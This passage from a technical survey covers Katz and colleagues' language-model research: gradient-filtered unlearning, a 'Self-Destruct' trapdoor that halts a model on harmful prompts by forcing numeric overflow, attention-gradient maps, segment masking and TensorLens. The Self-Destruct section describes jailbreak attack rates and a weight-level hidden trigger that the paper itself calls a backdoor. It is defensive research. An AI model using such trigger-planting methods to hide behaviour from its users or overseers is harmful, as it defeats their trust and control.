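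The most important change is a filter on the gradient. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2025) proves that a small update leaves the loss on retained data unchanged only if the update is at right angles to that data's gradients, which makes such filters attractive. In a model with two weights, if the gradient of the retained data is (1, 0) and the forgetting update is (3, 4), the update raises the retained loss by about 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3. A filter that shrinks the update's first entry to 0.3 reduces this rise to about 0.3 and keeps most of the update. ERASE similarly weakens the parts of each update that lie along the main directions of the knowledge to be kept. The rule holds only for small steps, so a long run of updates can still do harm.

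The second change is that ERASE takes the error only from tokens that carry meaning, so that the model doesn't also unlearn how to use words like "the". The third is that ERASE gives each example a target loss and stops raising the loss once it reaches that target. Without a stopping point, pushing up the loss on the unwanted text, which is a simple way to unlearn, can go on indefinitely and wreck the model. A target of 3, for instance, would mean that the model still gives the old answer a probability of about 5%.

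Waizman, Katz and Wolf tested ERASE on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, using four families of models and two sizes of forget set. ERASE had the highest overall score and the best privacy score of the methods compared, and the models stayed almost as useful as before. On MUSE-News, where the task is to forget whole news articles, a program that recognises names picked out the passages to target. ERASE was best there at both forgetting and retaining, and its privacy score was closest to that of a model retrained without the articles. It trains without a reference model or a loss on retained data.

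Unlearned knowledge often returns, so benchmark scores like these are most convincing alongside a test that tries to bring it back. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* includes such a test. Before computing an update, CIR finds the most common directions among a layer's activations and output gradients and removes them. The Backward Lens rebuilds a gradient from the same two sets of vectors, while CIR uses them to decide what to leave out. On biohazard facts in Llama-3.1-8B, CIR lowered accuracy after an attack 30 times more than Circuit Breakers, the leading earlier method. This is a good sign for selective updates in general, but it doesn't show how durable ERASE's removals are.

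### Self-Destruct: weights that halt the model

In *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026) change the weights of a single attention head so that the model's computation breaks down when it starts to process a harmful request. The change leaves the model's knowledge in place.

The method depends on the limited range of BF16, the number format in which many current models run. BF16 cannot hold a number above about 3.39 × 10³⁸. A larger result becomes infinity, and further arithmetic on infinity tends to give undefined values. Once these reach the end of the model, there are no valid probabilities for the next token. The software then either stops with an error or, if it always picks the top-ranked token, repeats the same one, which for Llama-3 is an exclamation mark.

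Katz and colleagues run the model on 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts and collect the hidden states that enter an attention layer. They then look for directions that are almost absent from the harmless states and as strong as possible in the harmful ones. For example, if hidden states had three entries and the harmless ones all had the form (p, q, 0), a harmful state such as (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) would stand out in the third entry, so the direction (0, 0, 1) would separate them. Because harmful prompts vary, the method first sorts them into groups and finds directions for each group.

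The last step multiplies these directions by a huge factor and adds them to the head's query and key weights. For a harmless prompt, the addition contributes almost nothing, and the head works as before. For a harmful one, the query and key each still fit in BF16 but become so large that their product does not. The model then usually halts at the first token of its answer. The check requires no extra computation because it is part of the forward pass.

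The experiments cover ten models from five families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and four sets of jailbreak prompts. A separate model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Self-Destruct cut the average success rate across the four sets from about 45% to 8% on Mistral-7B and from 27% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B. According to the paper, attacks succeeded least often with Self-Destruct on every model except Llama-3.2-1B. The detailed results show two more exceptions, which leaves it ahead of the other defences tested on seven of the ten models. On Falcon3-7B, asking the model to judge each prompt first worked better (4.5% against 6.5%), and on Gemma-2-9B that method tied with Self-Destruct.

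The damage to ordinary use varies a lot between models. Falcon3-7B halted on none of the harmless test questions, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to answer 36% of the questions in one set about everyday physical situations, up from 1% before. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across four question sets fell from about 80% to 75%.

Some of the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Falcon3-7B's score on science questions rose from 61% to 79% with the trap in one attention head, and there is no obvious reason why the trap would help. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1% on the everyday physics questions even without the trap, although each has only two options and guessing would get about half of them right. The scores may partly reflect whether a model's answers were in the expected format, which would make them a weak measure of how much ability the safeguard preserves. Each set also had only 100 questions.

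When Katz and colleagues tried to fine-tune models protected by Self-Destruct, the gradients came out undefined in every batch, even on harmless text that doesn't trigger the safeguard in normal use. The undefined gradients block attempts to train the safeguard away, and they defeated a jailbreak method that uses gradients to search for prompts. But they also prevent a model's owner from fine-tuning it after the safeguard is added.

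The same technique can work with triggers other than harm. In one test the trigger was a secret passcode, which would let developers recognise their own model. In another it was a set of questions that test for social bias, and the trap fired on all the held-out ones. The paper calls this complete suppression of biased responses, but halting on every question also prevents the model from giving fair answers.

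The trap behaved the same way on several Nvidia chips and on Apple's, but Katz and colleagues did not test it on models compressed into smaller number formats, which have different limits. They calibrated it on one set of harmful prompts, which may cover only a narrow range of attacks. They do not guarantee that it will work against every kind of user, and present it as a complement to other defences.

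### Safety and misuse in Katz's papers

The papers contain little about AI risk in general. An alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a US funder, supported the Backward Lens, but the paper's impact statement is brief. In it, Katz and colleagues write that they see no social consequence they must single out. They add that others could use their methods to edit models, and hope that this will serve "developing better and safer models, rather than promoting harmful content."

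Self-Destruct, part of Katz's doctoral research at Tel Aviv University, addresses the misuse and misalignment of language models, which it calls "a central safety concern". In the ethics statement, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is itself a backdoor, which someone could use to manipulate data or users, or to attack hardware. They also expect a hidden shutdown trigger to raise questions of transparency and trust. They still released the code so that others can check the results, and asked people to use it responsibly.

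## Attention: its gradients, its mask and a whole-model view

Imprint and shift describes how a gradient step changes the MLP layers, but the step also changes the attention layers. VISIT had found that queries, keys and values share almost no vocabulary, so the logit lens is less helpful for attention. In *Reversed Attention* (NAACL 2025), Katz and Wolf instead turn the gradients of the query and key matrices into a map of the prompt that shows where training would make a head attend more or less.

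### How Reversed Attention works

When an attention head processes a token, it has a row A of attention weights for the tokens so far. The backward pass supplies an error vector for the head's output. The dot product of that error vector with token j's value vector, eⱼ, measures how fast the loss would rise if the head put more weight on token j.

The head can't change one weight by itself, because softmax makes the weights add up to 1. More attention for one token means less for the others, so what matters is whether a token's e is above or below the average. The derivative of the loss with respect to the head's raw scores is therefore

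r = A ⊙ (e − e·A)

Here ⊙ multiplies two rows entry by entry, and e·A is the attention-weighted average of e. Katz and Wolf's version also contains a constant scale factor. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give the same formula in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*.

Suppose A = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and e = (1, −1, 0). The weighted average is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and r is (0.40, −0.36, −0.04). Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first token's score and raises the other two. Subtracting r from the raw scores would change the weights to about (0.34, 0.44, 0.21). The third token gains a little even though its e is zero, because zero is below the average.

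Katz and Wolf stack the rows for all the tokens into a triangular matrix, like an ordinary attention map, and call it Reversed Attention. Each of its rows sums to 0, rather than to 1 as in ordinary attention. Because the formula multiplies by A, a token that the head currently ignores gets an entry near zero, even if attending to it would help a great deal. The map shows what one gradient step would change, so it may miss some tokens the head ought to use.

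Training doesn't adjust the scores directly. It adjusts W_Q and W_K, and the map determines how. The error vector for a token's query is a sum of keys, weighted by that token's row of the map:

δ_q = r₁k₁ + r₂k₂ + … + rₙkₙ

Since the update goes against δ_q, the query moves toward keys with negative entries and away from keys with positive ones. A token's key likewise moves toward the queries with negative entries in its column. So a negative entry means training pulls the query and key together. One sentence in the preprint states the opposite, but a figure caption and the experiments in the same paper agree with the derivation. The gradient of W_V doesn't involve the new map, because the error reaches the values through the ordinary attention weights.

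### Cherry tomatoes and the city of Paris

Katz and Wolf gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of", with "tomato" as the target. In one of the heads with the largest Reversed Attention, ordinary attention goes mostly to the line break that opens the input. Many heads attend to the first token in this way when they are not performing a particular function. The reversed map is nearly empty except for the row of the last token, "of". Training would move the query of "of" toward the key of "tomato" and away from the key of the line break. When Katz and Wolf changed the target to "cherry", the same head's reversed map highlighted "Cherry" instead.

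The other rows are probably empty because this head is in the model's last layer, not because of anything specific to the head. It is in layer 11, which is the last layer if the count starts at zero. The other rows there have to be zero for the same reason that the earlier tokens' error vectors are zero in the last MLP layer.

The choice of "tomato" over the other words in the prompt is more informative, and a second example tests this kind of choice better. GPT-2 XL continues "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of" with "Florence". With "Paris" as the target, a head in layer 30 has a negative entry for "France" and a positive one for "Italy", so training would strengthen its attention to "France". With "Rome" as the target, training would strengthen its attention to "Italy". The forward pass is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the target. Katz and Wolf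 caution that such a map shows how training would repurpose a head, and doesn't necessarily explain what the head does now.

### Ranking the heads

If large entries mark the heads that matter, they should help find a small set of heads that can do a task. Katz and Wolf tested this on 21 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's antonym. In 15 of them, the model has to infer the task from solved examples in the prompt, and in the other six an ordinary sentence states it. They switched off every attention head, then switched the heads back on in order from largest to smallest Reversed Attention. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of heads switched on, so an order that restores accuracy with fewer heads scores higher.

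The main comparison is with causal mediation, which disables one head at a time and measures the effect on the output. The table gives some results for GPT-2 XL, along with two simple baselines from the paper's appendix: a random order and an order from the last layer to the first.

| Task | Examples in prompt | Random | Last layer first | Causal mediation | Reversed Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
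| Antonym | 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Antonym | 5 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Country's capital | 1 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Country's capital | 5 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Middle item of three | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Middle item of three | 5 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Reversed Attention usually does better than causal mediation when the prompt contains five or ten examples, but with five examples, causal mediation is slightly ahead on putting verbs into the past tense (0.68 against 0.65). Causal mediation also tends to do better with few or no examples, when the model often fails at the task. One possible reason is that a gradient identifies heads that could reduce the loss, and when the model is failing, these may not be the heads that produce its few correct answers.

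The last-layer-first order does not depend on the task, yet on antonyms it performs as well as Reversed Attention with one example and comes fairly close to causal mediation with five. Some of both methods' performance may therefore come from favouring late layers.

Switching on the heads with the largest ordinary attention maps first works badly, but on Llama2-7B the opposite order is a strong competitor to Reversed Attention. When that model completes plain sentences about capital cities, starting with the heads that have the smallest maps scores 0.58, against 0.43 for Reversed Attention. This makes sense if the largest maps belong to idle heads, since a map is largest when each token attends to only one token.

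Reversed Attention takes much less compute than causal mediation. It needs one forward and one backward pass per example, whereas causal mediation needs a forward pass for every head, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads. Katz and Wolf used 25 examples per task, which requires 25 forward and 25 backward passes for Reversed Attention and about 30,000 forward passes for causal mediation. They don't claim their method is the best way to locate important heads, and they note that other gradient-based methods might do as well or better.

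### Attention patching

While the ranking uses only the size of each map, attention patching uses its contents to change the model's behavior without changing its weights. Katz and Wolf computed Reversed Attention on 25 training examples of a task, averaged the maps for each head, multiplied the averages by −30 and added them to the head's ordinary attention on new prompts. The factor is negative because, according to the derivation, negative entries mark the tokens that should receive more attention. Each row of the map sums to zero, so each row of the patched attention still sums to 1, although individual attention weights can fall below zero.

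With one example in the prompt, patching raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on antonyms from 18% to 56%, slightly above the 53% that the unpatched model reaches with five examples. On a task that asks for a word with a capital letter, accuracy without any examples rose from 0% to 94%. But accuracy on naming the country of a landmark stayed at zero without examples, and English-to-French translation hardly improved. A patched prompt with no examples isn't quite comparable with an unpatched one, because the maps were built from 25 solved examples.

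As a control, Katz and Wolf injected averaged ordinary attention maps instead. This raised accuracy on the antonym task with one example to 43%, so more than half of the gain on that task doesn't depend on gradients. But the control's effect is erratic. With ten examples, it cut GPT-2 XL's accuracy at choosing the middle item of three from 97% to 0%, while Reversed Attention raised it from 97% to 100%.

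The patch refers to positions in the prompt, so every prompt must have the same format and number of tokens. An entry that strengthens attention to the seventh token is useless if the relevant word is now the ninth. Katz and Wolf write that full gradient descent works better than patching, which they offer as evidence that the maps reflect the attention a task requires.

### Segment-based masking

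Katz's other attention paper from December 2024, *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (Katz, Ringel and colleagues, 2024), changes the model rather than interpreting it. GPT-style models use a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. In "Lionel Messi plays for", the hidden state at "Messi" can't take "plays for" into account. The mask is necessary while a model writes its answer, because the later tokens don't exist yet, but the whole prompt is available from the start. The paper's method, Masked Attention by Segment (MAS), lifts the restriction within the prompt.

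A mask is a matrix that the model adds to the raw attention scores before softmax. An entry of 0 leaves a score as it is, and −∞ reduces the attention weight to zero. If token i is attending to token j, the MAS rule is

M[i, j] = 0 if j ≤ i or S(i) = S(j), and −∞ otherwise

where S(i) is the segment that contains token i. The first condition is the ordinary causal rule, and the second lets tokens in the same segment attend to each other in both directions. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) is one segment and the user's message is another. The model's answer stays causal. If tokens 1 and 2 form the system prompt and tokens 3 to 5 the user's message, token 3 can attend to all five, but token 1 can attend only to the first two.

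Keeping the two prompts apart saves computation. A chatbot often uses the same long system prompt for every user, so its operator can process it once and store the result. If system tokens could attend to the user's message, the stored result would be wrong for each new message. Merging the two segments made little difference to accuracy.

Developers of earlier models had trained them from scratch with a similar mask, but Katz and colleagues wanted to adapt existing models. They fine-tuned seven models on 170,000 samples from eight sets of reasoning questions, once with the causal mask and once with MAS, then tested them on the same eight sets. To save memory they used LoRA, which trains small additions to chosen weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows average accuracy, first when they applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, then when they also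 applied it to the key matrix and two MLP matrices.

| Model | Causal, two matrices | MAS, two matrices | Causal, five matrices | MAS, five matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3 | 68.6 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.0 | 82.3 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 85.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.7 | 85.5 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
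| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 88.8 |

MAS has the higher average in every row, even though Katz and colleagues chose the learning rates that worked best for the causal mask. The size of the gain is less reliable. Qwen2.5-3B gains 6 points with two trained matrices but only 0.9 with five. Half of the larger gain comes from a single question set, HellaSwag, on which the causal version scored 66.7% with two trained matrices and 91.8% with five. Much of the 6-point gain probably arose because the causal version trained poorly with two matrices.

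HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a short narrative, is also where MAS does worst. Accuracy fell for four of the seven models with two trained matrices and for all seven with five. HellaSwag's prompts are longer than those of the other sets, and the fine-tuning cut texts off at 256 tokens. Katz and colleagues suggest this as the cause, but they didn't rerun the experiment with a higher limit. If length is the problem, it matters in practice because real prompts are often far longer than 256 tokens.

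The new mask works only in a model that has trained with it. When Katz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 with the causal mask and then ran it with MAS, average accuracy was 0% for the 1B model and 5.5% for the 3B model. Guessing would do much better on multiple-choice questions, so the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Models fine-tuned with MAS and run with the causal mask did better, averaging 35.1% for the 1B model and 64.4% for the 3B model. Adapting a model to MAS takes fairly little compute. On one graphics card, 10,000 training steps took about 40 minutes for the 1B model, although the main experiments ran for 63,000 steps.

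After fine-tuning with MAS, some heads attend to later tokens. In layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B, one head attends almost exclusively to the next token, except at the boundary between the system prompt and the user's message and from the point where the answer begins. Other heads keep their old backward-looking patterns. MAS had no advantage over the causal mask when only the MLP matrices were trained, which fits the idea that the attention matrices have to learn to use the later tokens.

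### TensorLens: one operator for the whole model

An attention map describes a single head and leaves out the MLP layers. To get an overview of a model, researchers often average the maps within each layer and multiply the averages across layers, a method called attention rollout. *TensorLens*, by Atad, Zimerman and colleagues including Katz and Wolf (2026), instead represents the whole transformer as one linear operator that depends on the input.

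A transformer isn't linear, but it becomes linear if we freeze certain numbers from a forward pass. For example, at x = 3, the function x² gives the same result as multiplying x by 3. If we freeze that 3, we get the linear function 3x, which equals x² at x = 3 but not at nearby points. At x = 3.1, it gives 9.3 instead of 9.61.

Atad and colleagues do this for every nonlinear step. They freeze each head's attention weights and the standard deviation that layer norm divides by. For each MLP neuron, they freeze the ratio of its output to its input. GELU turns an input of 2 into about 1.95, for example, so they treat that neuron as multiplication by 0.977. The remaining steps, such as multiplying by a weight matrix or adding to the residual stream, are already linear apart from constant terms, which Atad and colleagues track separately.

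An ordinary attention map has one number for each pair of tokens, which isn't enough here, because the MLP layers also mix the entries within each token's vector. The combined operator therefore needs a whole matrix for each pair of tokens. For a prompt of L tokens with hidden states of d entries, it is a tensor T of size L × d × L × d. For a GPT-style block, it has the form

T_block = (I + M·N₂)(I + A·N₁)

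where A stands for attention, M for the MLP layer, N₁ and N₂ for the two layer norms, and I for the residual stream, which passes the input through unchanged. Multiplying the blocks together gives the operator for the whole model.

People can read the tensor only after it is reduced back to one number per pair of tokens. One way is to take the norm of each pair's matrix. Another is to measure how much each input token contributes to the score of a chosen output token. Apart from the constant terms, these contributions add up exactly to that score.

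The operator is exact only for the input that produced it. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on its error when the input changes by a small amount ε:

error ≤ ‖T‖·‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

F is the real model and X is the original input. The bound is weak because simply assuming that the output stays the same would give an error equal to the second term alone, which is never larger than the whole bound. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the operator describes the model accurately on inputs other than X.

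In one set of tests, they masked up to 30% of the input tokens, starting with those the method ranked as most important, and measured how far the model's final hidden state moved. On film reviews with BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, their better variant scored 0.158, while all the rollout and averaging methods scored below 0.09. Results on an image model were similar. On models that predict the next token, the advantage disappeared. TensorLens tied with a simple average of refined attention maps on Pythia-1B and lost to it on Phi-1.5 (0.892 against 0.934).

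Atad and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction relies mostly on nearby words, so a good ranking makes less difference. Their result for Gemma3-270M supports this. That model also reads from left to right, but they had trained it to classify the sentiment of reviews. On that task, TensorLens scored 0.049, against 0.024 for the best alternative.

In a second experiment, Atad and colleagues tested whether the operator carries over to new inputs. They averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as the pair "teacher" and "school", and applied the average to other subjects, such as "doctor". On Pythia-1B, the averaged tensor matched the model's own answer more often than an earlier linear method did on most of the relations. Both methods were close to chance on some, including the typical age of people in an occupation. The earlier method may have been at a disadvantage,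 because it was built for hidden states partway through a model and here had to start from the input embeddings. As with attention patching, the averaged examples had to have the same number of tokens.

The tensor's size is the main obstacle to wider use. Pythia-1B's hidden states have 2,048 entries, so the full tensor for a prompt of 128 tokens would contain about 69 billion numbers. Atad and colleagues compute only the part for one output token, which reduces this to about 537 million. Even so, memory limited their experiments to models of roughly a billion parameters and prompts of moderate length.
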